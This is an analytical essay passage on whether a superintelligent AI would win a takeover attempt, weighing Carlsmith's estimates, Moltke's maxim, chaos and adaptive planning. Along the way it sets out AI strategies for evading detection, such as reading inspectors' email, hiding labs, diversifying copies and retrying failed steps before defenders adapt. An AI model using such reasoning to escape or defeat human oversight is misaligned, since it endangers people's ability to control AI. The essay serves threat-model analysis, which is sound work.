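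Her comparison with corporations has a similar limitation. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, and they haven't taken over the world. One obvious explanation is that they consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate. Grace accepts that there may be explanations like this, but says the argument for AI risk then has to include them. An ASI running on computers wouldn't consist of people who could refuse, although it might still depend on people outside it.

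### Carlsmith's 40 percent

Few critics estimate the AI's chances of winning the conflict itself. Carlsmith comes close in a report where he breaks the scenario of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and estimates how likely each one is if all the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above it |
|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, powerful AIs that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
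| There are strong incentives to build such AIs | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

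Multiplying these numbers gives about 5 percent. The fifth claim is the closest to the question of who would win, but it assumes that people are already using misaligned AIs and that these AIs have done more damage than six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thinks such a world would be in serious trouble, yet he gives it a 60 percent chance of avoiding disempowerment by 2070.

The 40 percent therefore differs from the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. Leaving out attempts that people stop before much harm occurs makes it higher, and leaving out takeovers that finish after 2070 makes it lower. The other 60 percent includes outcomes besides human victory. Carlsmith considers one in which people can't remove the AIs and have to share power with them, though he doubts that such an arrangement would be stable.

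The AIs Carlsmith has in mind are also much weaker than an ASI might be. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, but they needn't do so at all of them. Carlsmith calls this an important difference from Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. Such an AI might be brilliant at persuasion but mediocre at hacking, and might not be able to get the computing power to improve. Someone could agree with Carlsmith's 40 percent estimate and still think an ASI would have a 95 percent chance of winning.

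In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. The updated report doesn't give new figures for the separate claims, so readers can't tell from it whether he still believes the 40 percent. To get above 10 percent by changing only that number, he would have had to raise it to at least 78 percent. He describes all his estimates as unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the six claims, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

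### Many steps or many routes

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees with Carlsmith that the risk is at least 5 percent but thinks this number is "much too low". According to the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith describes a catastrophe that happens only if all six of his conditions are true, whereas Soares describes many conditions, any one of which would be enough to cause one.

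A sceptic writing in Scientific American says that AI doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs, and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. He quotes the engineering professor Alan Winfield, whose series starts with people building an AI equal to a human. That AI then has to understand how it works and make itself superintelligent. These are sensible reasons to doubt that a takeover will ever happen, but they aren't evidence about who would win a conflict with a superintelligent AI that already exists.

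Counting the steps can't settle how likely a takeover is, because people can describe the same takeover as a series of required steps or as a choice of routes. An AI that needs money and then weapons has to complete two steps, but if it could get the money by trading or by theft, it also has two routes to the first step. The number of steps or routes matters much less than how strongly success at one is correlated with success at the others.

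Suppose that a takeover requires five steps and that each one looks 80 percent likely to work. If the steps are independent, the takeover has only about a 33 percent chance of working. But perhaps there is an 80 percent chance that the AI is capable enough to do all five steps and a 20 percent chance that it can't do any of them. In that case, each step still looks 80 percent likely to work, and the takeover as a whole is also 80 percent likely to work.

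Carlsmith recognises this problem. He says that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims have come true, and so may treat the later ones as less connected than they are. They may also hesitate to call any single claim almost certain, so each added claim pushes the overall probability too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". But Carlsmith warns that using very few claims can hide necessary conditions. He tried rewriting his argument with three claims instead of six and again got about 5 percent. He acknowledges that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

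Having many plans doesn't guarantee that an AI would succeed, because the plans might share a weakness. Ten plans for taking over the world might all require the AI to stay hidden for a year. If it had a 30 percent chance of staying hidden, more plans of the same kind couldn't raise its overall chance of success above 30 percent. Someone who thinks the AI would almost certainly win has to believe either that its plans share no such weakness or that it could easily overcome it.

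Reliance on secrecy might be a common weakness of AI takeover plans. Carlsmith notes that factories and laboratories are hard to hide, but adds that AIs might eventually operate openly, with some people supporting them. Mowshowitz's ten-step plan assumes that AIs could do so.

### Would the AI probably lose?

Grace and Kraus argue only that a superintelligent AI might not win. Grace concludes that catastrophe from AI is reasonable to worry about, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Carlsmith's estimate is only 40 percent, but it is for weaker AIs, and he doesn't claim that a superintelligent one would probably lose.

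Lee comes closest to the strong version. He finds it implausible that a rogue AI could outsmart billions of people, especially when they can ask other AIs for advice. In the comments on an earlier article in Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, trying to build an army big enough to overpower civilisation. It would need factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factories were for. The workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. If the AI chose a deserted island instead, it would have to build ports and airports first, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of guns but not the heavy equipment needed for a world war. Lee expects people would stop any such project long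 before it threatened the world.

This argument works well against an AI that needs to build its own army, but less well against one that uses an engineered disease, as Sable does, because a laboratory is much easier to hide than an arms industry. The AI might also use machines that people had already built. One reader suggests it could take control of an Amazon warehouse, where workers already follow a computer's instructions about what to pack and ship. Lee accepts that a superintelligent AI might think of something he hasn't.

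Lee also agrees with another reader that if people put AIs in charge of everything, they will be in trouble if the AIs turn against them. He proposes keeping AIs away from weapons and other important infrastructure, but admits that people may not have the discipline to do so. His confidence therefore depends partly on people refusing AIs the kind of access that Karnofsky expects businesses to grant.

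## Why plans fail against an opponent

Lee argues against Yudkowsky and Soares with the maxim that no plan survives contact with the enemy. It is a loose version of a sentence by Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, the chief of the Prussian General Staff who directed Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 and the German victory over France in 1870–71. Moltke's own claim was weaker, and he went on winning after his plans had failed. This weakens the hope that the maxim seems to offer humanity, that even an ASI's best plan might fail once people fought back.

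### What Moltke wrote

The sentence comes from Moltke's 1871 essay "On Strategy". In a modern translation on WIST, a collection of quotations, he writes that no operational plan "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force." He is referring to plans for a whole campaign and to a battle with the enemy's main army, rather than a small skirmish. He claims only that the plan is uncertain after that battle, whereas in the popular version it doesn't survive. The *Yale Book of Quotations* version, reproduced in a mailing-list discussion titled *There's an old saying*, also includes the words "with any certainty".

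Moltke's reason for the maxim is that a battle, won or lost, changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what comes after it. Even a general who wins more easily than expected needs a new plan. The maxim leaves out the opportunities a battle creates. In *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, a history he wrote in his late eighties, Moltke adds that the first clash makes some of a commander's intentions impractical but makes possible other things that had seemed impossible.

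Moltke concluded that strategy is "a system of ad hoc expedients" (as translated in CNAS's *Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy*, 2008), meaning measures that serve for the moment. But he also called it "the development of an original idea in accordance with continually changing circumstances", so the commander keeps the original idea while changing how he carries it out.

This affected how Moltke gave orders. In his introduction to *Moltke on the Art of War*, the historian Daniel Hughes says that Moltke wanted commanders to order as little as possible, leave the details to their subordinates, and ask only for what was practicable. But Moltke planned in great detail where the enemy couldn't interfere. Before the war with France, his staff worked out the day and hour each body of troops would leave, how long its train journey would take, and where it would stop for refreshments. Two weeks after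 the king ordered mobilisation, 300,000 men were on or beyond the Rhine. According to Moltke, nobody had needed to change the original instructions.

### How the plan of 1870 broke down

Moltke's plan for the invasion of France was mostly a set of aims. The three German armies, with 384,000 men in total, were to stay close together, attack the French wherever they found them, and drive them north, away from the fertile southern provinces, while advancing on Paris. He planned only the advance to the frontier in detail. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, he then intended to cross the river Saar on a wide front on 9 August and hold the French in place while his forces went round their flanks.

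The two sides had already fought near the frontier. Three days before the crossing was due, two unplanned battles broke out. General Steinmetz, who commanded the smallest of the armies, wanted the glory of attacking first, so he disobeyed Moltke and sent his men down roads reserved for the neighbouring army. On 6 August, German troops found the French on the heights of Spicheren, mistook them for a rearguard covering a retreat, and attacked.

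On the same day, the Crown Prince of Prussia was gathering his army near Wörth, in Alsace, and expected no battle until the next day. One of his brigade commanders decided to seize a river crossing, and the brigade ran into a large French force. The Bavarians nearby had orders to advance if they heard guns, so they joined in. The Crown Prince then ordered his army not to bring on a battle. The Bavarians obeyed and withdrew, but General Kirchbach, in the centre, decided it was too late to stop and kept attacking on his own responsibility.

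The Germans won both battles, but Moltke had lost his chance to surround the French on the Saar. *Franco Prussian war plans what plans* (2009), a blog post, quotes the historian Michael Howard's remark that Moltke's own subordinates were more likely than the French to disrupt his plans.

Moltke kept his aims but made new plans. By late August he had trapped one French army in the fortress of Metz and was advancing on Paris. When he learned that a second army was marching to relieve Metz, he turned his forces north and surrounded the second army at Sedan, where Emperor Napoleon III surrendered with it on 2 September.

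If the maxim means that a side whose plan fails will lose, the campaign refutes it. The campaign is weaker evidence that good improvisation wins wars, because the Germans also had more men and the French were badly disorganised. Moltke is also not a neutral witness. In the preface to Moltke's history, his nephew recalls him saying that writers always dress up military history for effect, and that patriotism requires them to protect the prestige of the army's famous men.

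### Friction

Moltke owed much of his thinking to Carl von Clausewitz, an earlier Prussian general, and Hughes calls Moltke the key link between Clausewitz's philosophy and what the Prussian army did. In *On War*, Clausewitz defines strategy as the use of battles to achieve the war's aim. Generals therefore have to continue making strategy in the field, because the results of battles keep forcing them to change the overall plan.

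Plans also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the enemy. Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accidents, delays and errors that separate real war from war on paper. He thought that everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult. He compared a general to a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey by evening. The traveller finds no fresh horses at the next station, then hilly country and bad roads, and is glad to reach a poor inn late at night. No single mishap matters much, but they add up. An army has more of them because it is made up of many people, any of whom can cause a delay.

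The French plan of 1870 shows how much harm friction can do. By Moltke's account, France meant to strike first, crossing the Rhine to cut the south German states off from the north while its fleet landed troops on the north German coast. But the railways could take only 100,000 men to Strasbourg at first, and another 150,000 had to get off at Metz. Reservists crowded the stations because their depots often didn't know where their regiments were. Staff officers had maps of Germany but not of France. When Napoleon III ordered an advance, his marshals told him the army was in no condition to advance. France gave up the invasion of south Germany before the first major battle.

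An ASI would probably suffer less from friction than a nineteenth-century army did. Its copies wouldn't get tired, and if they all had the same goal, none would disobey orders for the sake of glory. But any people it paid or deceived could still misunderstand their instructions, turn up late or lose their nerve.

### The Moltke objection

The Moltke objection applies these ideas to an AI takeover:

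1. To take over, an ASI would have to carry out a plan against people who resist it.
2. By resisting, people would change the situation in ways that the ASI could not foresee in detail.
3. A plan that depends on details the planner cannot foresee will probably break down.
4. If its plan broke down, the ASI might fail to take over.
5. Therefore, an ASI's victory is not assured.

The conclusion follows, but someone who gives the ASI a 99 percent chance of winning can accept the whole argument. The argument would challenge that estimate only if the fourth premise were that an ASI whose plan broke down would *often* fail. The other premises don't support that stronger claim. Moltke's plan broke down on 6 August, yet the French emperor surrendered less than four weeks later.

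Moltke came closer to the stronger claim in an 1890 letter to the English writer Spenser Wilkinson, who printed it in translation in *The Brain of an Army*. Moltke wrote that neither the commander nor the statesman can set himself a goal in advance that he is certain to reach. This is about the purpose of a war as well as the plan, so it counts against anyone who thinks victory is guaranteed. But he was again writing about certainty, and he didn't say how often the better side fails.

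The first premise isn't always true, because people can resist only what they know about. If an ASI prepared in secret, it would face no uncertainty from an opponent's reactions until people noticed something, so it could plan its preparations in as much detail as Moltke planned his railway timetables. Friction could still disrupt those preparations, and an accident might expose the ASI. But people might also notice too late to do much. An attack that disabled most of the world's armed forces in a day would face little resistance, although an ASI would have to be remarkably well prepared to carry it out.

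The objection is convincing against detailed scripts. Nobody should believe a story in which an AI writes down fifty steps, foresees every countermeasure, and carries out the plan exactly as written. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim this, and they offer Sable's story only as an example of how a takeover might go. The objection is also a good reason to doubt any takeover that depends on a long series of precisely timed moves, especially if the AI couldn't change them after starting.

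But the objection applies to the defenders' plans too. A government might plan to detect a rogue AI, warn the companies whose computers it was using, and have them cut the power. By then the AI might have moved to other computers, or persuaded one of the companies that the warning was a hoax. The defenders would also face plenty of friction. France had trouble getting a single army to its trains in 1870, and shutting down an AI that had spread around the world might require dozens of governments and thousands of companies to act together.

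If both sides' plans are unreliable, the weaker side benefits. In a simple model, the stronger side has an advantage of 2 points, luck adds or subtracts a random amount, and the stronger side wins if the total is above zero. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the stronger side wins about 98 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 4 points, it wins about 69 percent of the time. More luck would bring this closer to 50 percent, but never below it.

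So unpredictability can be a good reason to lower a very high estimate of the ASI's chances, but it can't show that the stronger side will probably lose. The ASI also might not be stronger at the start. If it had escaped with a small amount of stolen computing power, humanity's armies and factories might outweigh its skill at planning. In that case, unpredictability would improve the ASI's chances.

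### How far ahead an ASI could see

Much of what surprises a general is knowable but hidden. The Germans at Spicheren mistook a French corps for a rearguard, and someone with satellite pictures and the French army's messages wouldn't have made that mistake. An ASI could remove much of this kind of uncertainty by collecting more information and analysing it better.

Some things are hard to predict even for someone who understands them perfectly. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the result completely. Heninger (2023) argues in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that this would limit any intelligence, however great. The article is from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI.

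Heninger simplifies pinball to a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has radius *R*, the gap between any two disks is at least *L*, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. If the ball is off course by a tiny distance *d*, it hits the disk at a slightly different place, where the curved surface faces a direction that is off by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this error to at least 2*d*/*R*, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, it is off course by at least 2*Ld*/*R*.

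With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold at each collision. An error the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, therefore grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 collisions. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should have struck the centre of a disk might miss it. Placing the ball more precisely would not solve this, because under quantum mechanics, fixing its position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody could ever predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

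Better measurement helps surprisingly little. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre loses track of it after about two collisions. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about four more, because the error grows fivefold with each collision and ln 1000 / ln 5 is about 4.3.

If conflicts worked like this, an ASI with far better information than its opponents would see only a little further ahead. That might still be enough to win. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that an AI only needs to beat humans, not physics, and a side that sees six steps ahead has a large advantage over one that sees two.

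Wars may also be nothing like pinball. The fivefold growth in errors comes from the size and spacing of the disks, and nobody has a comparable figure for war. Some human activities can be predicted far ahead. Moltke's staff could work out weeks of train journeys to the hour, though they couldn't foresee what one brigade commander would do at Wörth.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

According to Heninger, someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a consistently good strategy. If chaos limited planning that severely, humans couldn't succeed either, yet they grow food and fly aircraft despite chaotic weather. They have found enough regularity in the world to build a civilisation, and an ASI could use all of it. Chaos would protect humanity only if little useful regularity remained to be found, or if every way of taking over required predicting something chaotic. Either would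 be difficult to show, especially as human science is still making progress.

Heninger acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professional players catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers. They mostly avoid the disks, where the motion is chaotic. A comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. Even if "days" is an exaggeration, being unable to predict more than 12 bounces ahead clearly doesn't limit their scores much.

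A player who can correct the ball's course as it moves doesn't need to forecast its whole path. Suppose a machine can put the ball back on course to within a tenth of a millimetre before each collision. The error grows to half a millimetre by the time the ball reaches the next disk, and the machine corrects it again. The error never exceeds half a millimetre, even after a thousand collisions. If the machine made only the first correction, the ball would be more than 6 centimetres off course after four collisions.

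However, the corrections have to come soon enough. A machine that could act only after every third collision would have to correct errors of more than a centimetre. If it had to wait for a fourth, the ball might already have escaped. One critic of Heninger says that fast control, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. For example, experimental fusion reactors hold extremely hot, chaotic gas in place with control systems that are fast but not very clever. A motor can keep an upside-down pendulum upright by shaking its pivot fast enough, without predicting anything.

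An ASI could control events in this way only if it could see the effects of its actions and change them in time. It might adjust a propaganda campaign every hour as people responded. But it couldn't recall a pathogen that was already spreading, or make people forget that it had attacked them. An accurate forecast would matter most for steps like these, because the ASI would have little control over what followed.

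Another reader defends Heninger by arguing that intelligence can't make up for missing measurements. An AI that had read everything about a food's effect on health might still be unable to estimate the risk very precisely, because nobody had collected the right data. A critic replies that a player can be superb at a game without being able to predict it. MuZero, a game-playing program, plays Go better than any human, but often can't tell from a position which of two professionals will win. But as Heninger's defender says, Go is a completely defined game with perfect information. An ASI fighting people wouldn't know where everything was, so its ability to react might not protect it from a threat it hadn't detected.

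An ASI could also avoid some unpredictable contests. Someone who only wanted a high score at pinball could steer the ball with a magnet or reprogram the machine. Similarly, an ASI that feared an unpredictable police investigation might try to break into the computers where the police kept their evidence. This would have its own risks, but the ASI wouldn't have to predict what every detective would do.

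### An opponent who reacts on purpose

People would study an ASI's actions and look for ways to counter them. On a pinball table, by contrast, the disks stay where they are, so a correction that works once will work again. Clausewitz makes a similar distinction between crafts, which work on lifeless material, and war, which acts on something that reacts. Curculio's *Great Minds Think Alike* compares Moltke's maxim that no plan survives contact with the enemy to an old proverb from the Roman philosopher Seneca, in which a gladiator makes his plan in the arena. The gladiator watches his opponent's face, the movement of his hands and even the way he leans, which nobody could have described to him beforehand.

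The methods that work against chaos are less reliable against people. If an ASI avoided situations it couldn't predict, its opponents could try to force it into them, perhaps by suddenly disconnecting large parts of the internet. If it relied on constant corrections, they could feed it false reports so that it corrected in the wrong direction.

People can also make themselves unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses at random, giving each option an equal chance, will break even on average however clever the other player is. Inspectors looking for a rogue AI could roll dice to decide which data centres to visit, and greater intelligence wouldn't help the AI predict the rolls. If the inspectors had a 5 percent chance of finding it each week, it would have about a 7 percent chance of staying hidden for a year (0.95^52).

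But an ASI might be able to win without predicting its opponents' choices. A comment on Heninger's post mentions a Japanese laboratory's robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors. It uses a high-speed camera to see the other player's choice and a very fast hand to react in time, so it doesn't have to guess. Similarly, an ASI that could read the inspectors' email might learn which building they had chosen and leave before they arrived. The random inspections would work only if the inspectors could keep their choices secret until it was too late for the AI to move.

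People are also easier to manipulate than a pinball, because they act on beliefs that can be wrong. In 1870, the French kept an entire corps in Alsace because a small German force had appeared in the Black Forest. They also reinforced their left wing because they had heard that 40,000 Prussians had marched through Trier. Moltke says they issued and withdrew orders because of mere rumours. By reacting to things that weren't happening, they left their army scattered along the frontier while the Germans advanced in compact masses.

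An opponent who reacts isn't always harder to beat than one who does nothing. An amateur playing Stockfish reacts to every move, but most of these reactions make their own position worse. Human resistance would be most effective against an ASI where people could find a good reply without understanding its whole plan. For example, if they knew that a rogue AI was running in a single building, they could cut off the electricity.

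## When adapting, retrying and backup plans raise the chance of victory

Moltke won in 1870 by keeping his aim and changing how he pursued it. The adaptive-planner reply to the Moltke objection is that a capable ASI would do the same. It would expect surprises and choose plans in advance that could still work after several things had gone wrong, even if other plans were quicker. It would watch for signs that a step was failing, then revise the step, retry it, or switch to another route it had prepared.

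Yudkowsky and Soares rely on part of this reply when they say that an AI would have other schemes if one failed. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky says he has often seen people overlook such alternatives when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages.

Retrying helps only a planner who survives the first failure. Yudkowsky argues this about people in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on why humanity may get only one chance to build a safe superintelligence. He says the number of tries makes a huge difference to how manageable any project is, and that programmers would achieve much less if they could compile their code only once. He also warns against confusing the chance to retry part of a project with the chance to retry all of it. The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but they usually get only one try at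 the company because the money runs out.

Yudkowsky is warning the people who build AI, but his reasoning also applies to an AI that tries to take over. The AI might get hundreds of tries at raising money or breaking into servers but only one at taking over the world, if a bad enough failure led people to find and delete every copy of it. The strength of the adaptive-planner reply therefore depends on how often a failure would be that bad.

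### A campaign of ten steps

In a simple model, a takeover requires *n* steps, one after another, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*. Each failure has a probability *q* of ending the whole campaign, perhaps because people discover the AI and shut it down. Otherwise the AI can try the step again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

Let *s* be the chance that the AI eventually completes a given step. Its first try works with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the try fails but the campaign continues, and the AI is back where it started, with the same chance *s* as before. So *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*s*, which rearranges to

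*s* = *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

The chance of completing the whole campaign is *s*^*n*. For ten steps, the results are:

| Chance of success per try | Every failure is fatal (*q* = 1) | Half of failures are fatal (*q* = 0.5) | One failure in ten is fatal (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 58% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 39% |

If every failure is fatal, an AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time still loses about two campaigns out of three. The Moltke objection is strongest in this case. If only one failure in ten is fatal, the same AI wins 90 percent of the time without being any better at each step.

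The less skilled AI fails half of its tries. Yet if only one failure in ten is fatal, it wins 39 percent of the time, which is slightly better than the skilled AI does when it can't afford any mistakes. The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. The formula implies that the odds of eventually completing a step are the odds of succeeding on a single try, divided by *q*:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *q*.

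In this model, making failures ten times less likely to be fatal helps the AI exactly as much as multiplying its odds of success on each try by ten.

That is encouraging for the defenders, because they might be able to make a failed step more likely to end the AI's attempt even if they can't outthink it. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the skilled AI's chance of winning from 90 to 58 percent without making any individual step harder.

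The model also roughly indicates how skilled or hard to stop the AI must be for someone to be nearly certain that it would win. To complete ten steps 99 percent of the time, the AI needs odds of about 994 to 1 on each step. An AI that succeeds on 90 percent of its tries could reach those odds only if fewer than about one failure in 110 were fatal. One that succeeds on 99 percent of its tries could reach them even if one failure in ten were fatal. An ASI might be that skilled or that hard to stop, but being able to try again doesn't show that it would be either.

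### Steps that the AI can't repeat

The risk of a fatal failure would vary from step to step. If an AI lost money on the stock market, probably nobody would suspect a takeover attempt, but everyone would know if it attacked the world's armed forces and failed.

Suppose the skilled AI faces nine steps at which one failure in ten is fatal, and a last step at which any failure is fatal. Its chance of winning falls from 90 to 81 percent. If its chance of success at the last step were only 50 percent, its chance of winning the campaign would be about 45 percent. Its chance of winning could not exceed its chance of success at the step it couldn't repeat, however patiently it prepared.

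An AI could postpone that step until it had gathered more resources and information, and would then probably have a higher chance of success. It might also find a way to take control gradually, without ever attacking. The adaptive-planner reply is more convincing for a takeover like that than for one that ends in a single strike.

The model also leaves out time. *Contra EY*, a response to Yudkowsky, argues that an AI would need decades of physical trial and error to invent the machines it needed to destroy us, because it would depend on humans to run its experiments. The essay points out that the Wright brothers took four years to build their first successful prototype, and that the first mass-produced aeroplane came 23 years after that. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter in only 143 days during the Second World War, but by then engineers had decades of experience with aircraft.

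These examples can't show how long an ASI would take, because they don't separate the time inventors spent waiting for experiments from the time they spent thinking, raising money or persuading other people to help. An ASI might greatly shorten some of these. But the examples do suggest that retrying would be much faster with familiar technology than with new. An AI might retry a failed fraud the same afternoon, but it might have to wait months for another prototype if a new weapon failed.

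Such delays would matter most to an AI that often failed. In the model, when *q* is 0.1, the less skilled AI survives an average of about eight failures in each campaign it wins. A one-day delay after each failure would hardly matter, but six-month delays would add about four years, during which the AI would have to keep avoiding discovery. *Contra EY* also predicts that a visible failure would turn people against every machine capable of running the AI. If they managed to shut those machines down, *q* for a visible failure would be close to 1.

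### Backup plans and shared causes of failure

An AI could also prepare several complete plans. Suppose it has three, each with a 35 percent chance of success, and the failure of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.65^3, or about 27 percent, so the AI has about a 73 percent chance of winning.

However, the plans might share a weakness, such as a reliance on secrecy. Perhaps there is a 50 percent chance that people have a defence that defeats all three, such as a way to recognise the AI's activity on any computer network. If they don't, each plan has a 70 percent chance of success. Each plan on its own still has a 35 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the three works is now only 49 percent. If a single cause made all the plans succeed or fail together, the AI's chance would stay at 35 percent no matter how many plans it had.

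Yudkowsky describes a case in which one error made further repair impossible. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Nobody could go and fix it, but the engineers had foreseen such problems and built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates that any further repair would have needed. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

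Copies of an AI could share weaknesses in the same way. A thousand copies in different countries would protect an AI from a fire at one data centre, but not from a mistaken belief held by all of them. If one copy wrongly expected people to give in to blackmail, the others probably would too. If investigators learned to recognise one copy by its behaviour, they might be able to find the rest.

An ASI would presumably see this danger and try to make its backups different from one another. It might build AIs of several designs, or give some tasks to human accomplices who knew nothing about the others. But AIs of different designs might want different things, and accomplices might reveal what they knew. Identical copies are less likely to betray one another, so an AI that varied its backups could lose some of that advantage.

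Running several plans at once has another drawback, because any one of them might expose the others. If each of three plans has a 20 percent chance of alerting people to the AI, and these chances are independent, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one does. The AI could reduce this risk by keeping two plans in reserve, but it would then know less about whether they work.

An ASI might not learn enough from rehearsing a takeover. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, after an eleven-month flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked into the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that tests on Earth couldn't have reproduced those conditions exactly, and he uses the case to warn that people can't safely test an AI powerful enough to kill them. But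 an ASI would have similar difficulty testing a takeover, because people who didn't know they were under attack would behave differently from people who did. It could practise hacking and persuasion and run simulations, but it would have to do this in peacetime, before people were fighting back.

A planner usually gains more from alternatives at each step than from a second complete plan. If an AI has a 90 percent chance of success at each of ten steps, and any failure would normally end the campaign, then adding an equally good second plan that remains usable after the first fails lets it win about 58 percent of the time. If it instead has two independent ways of doing each step, and can safely try the second after the first fails, it completes each step 99 percent of the time and the whole campaign 90 percent of the time.

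This supports the adaptive-planner reply, since an AI that can change course at any point is much more dangerous than one that can only follow two fixed plans. It also shows how much people could gain by detecting the AI the first time it fails at any step, because a backup method for that step would then be of little use.

### Who learns more from a failure

People also adapt, which can limit how much an AI gains from retrying. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over on its first try and can survive any failure. If nothing changed between tries, it would have an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding within three tries and a 99.9 percent chance within ten. But suppose people learn enough from each failure to halve the AI's chance on the next try, to 25 percent, then 12.5 percent, and so on. Its chance of succeeding within three tries would then be about 67 percent, and even with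 unlimited tries it would be only about 71 percent.

How quickly people learn from each attempt makes a large difference. If the AI's chance of success on each try fell more slowly, from a half to a third, then a quarter, then a fifth, and so on, it would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding within nine tries and 99 percent within 99. With unlimited tries it would be certain to succeed eventually, even though people improved their defences after every attempt.

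If the AI learned faster than its opponents, each try could be more likely to succeed than the last. Suppose its odds of success start at 1 to 1 and double after each failure. It then has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding within three tries. But if half of its failures are fatal, its chance of success is only about 70 percent, compared with 67 percent for an AI that learns nothing. Learning adds so little because the AI often doesn't survive to use what it has learned.

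An ASI would have some advantages in learning from failure. It could think about a failure for the equivalent of years before people had met to discuss it, and it could pass what it learned to all its copies. It would also know what it had been trying to do, which the people involved might not. If a laboratory unknowingly working for an AI produced a useless sample, the staff might blame a bad batch of chemicals, and only the AI would learn anything important from the failure.

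People might gain the advantage if they caught one of the AI's copies. They could study the captured machine and its records, perhaps for months, while the other copies might know only that it had stopped answering. Those copies might not know whether someone had betrayed it, it had made a mistake, or investigators were already looking for them. The copies could report to each other more often to avoid this, but investigators might then be able to trace the messages.

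In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith notes that people can learn from failures that don't destroy them, including takeover attempts that they catch. The time between attempts also matters. He imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and copying itself onto servers in one country, and another AI later doing the same elsewhere. People would have much longer to regain control if the second escape came six months after the first than if it came a few days after. His AIs act separately, but timing would also matter if a single AI made repeated attempts. It would benefit from trying again before people repaired the weakness it had exploited, as long as it had understood its own mistake.

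People may also draw the wrong lesson. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along much of its border. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940, the Germans came through quickly under air cover, and France fell. Yudkowsky says the generals' experience had made them confident in false beliefs. Although the German battalions crossed the border one after another, France couldn't rebuild its defences between them.

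Even researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about how much people could learn in time. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky thinks that lessons from AIs too weak to kill everyone may not apply to stronger ones. Another commenter replies that the two disagree about how much of the learning would carry over, and that Yudkowsky doesn't specify this in his essay.

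That argument is about how to make AIs safe, but defenders would face a similar problem. They could study defeated attempts most thoroughly, but those would probably come from weaker or more careless AIs. A bank whose locks have stopped a hundred clumsy thieves may still be unprepared for someone who bribes the manager. However, some defences might work against a wide range of attackers. For example, giving each AI access to fewer machines would obstruct both a careless AI and a subtle one.

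### When the reply succeeds

The adaptive-planner reply answers the Moltke objection well if the AI could survive most of its failures, people would struggle to notice those failures or trace them to the AI, no single cause would defeat all its plans, and it would learn more from each failure than people did. An AI that had spread to many countries and was quietly earning money might meet all four conditions, while one confined to a single, closely watched data centre might meet none.

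The conditions are also likely to fail together. Once people recognised one failure as part of a takeover attempt, they could reexamine earlier incidents that had seemed harmless. They might search for other copies of the AI, which would make its next mistake more dangerous for it. They might also close a weakness that several of its plans relied on. An AI might therefore survive many failures easily and then lose almost everything after one more.

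Being discovered would hurt an AI much less if people couldn't remove it. It could keep trying in the open, and its chance of eventually winning might be high even if most of its plans failed.

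## What happened in cases where the first plan failed

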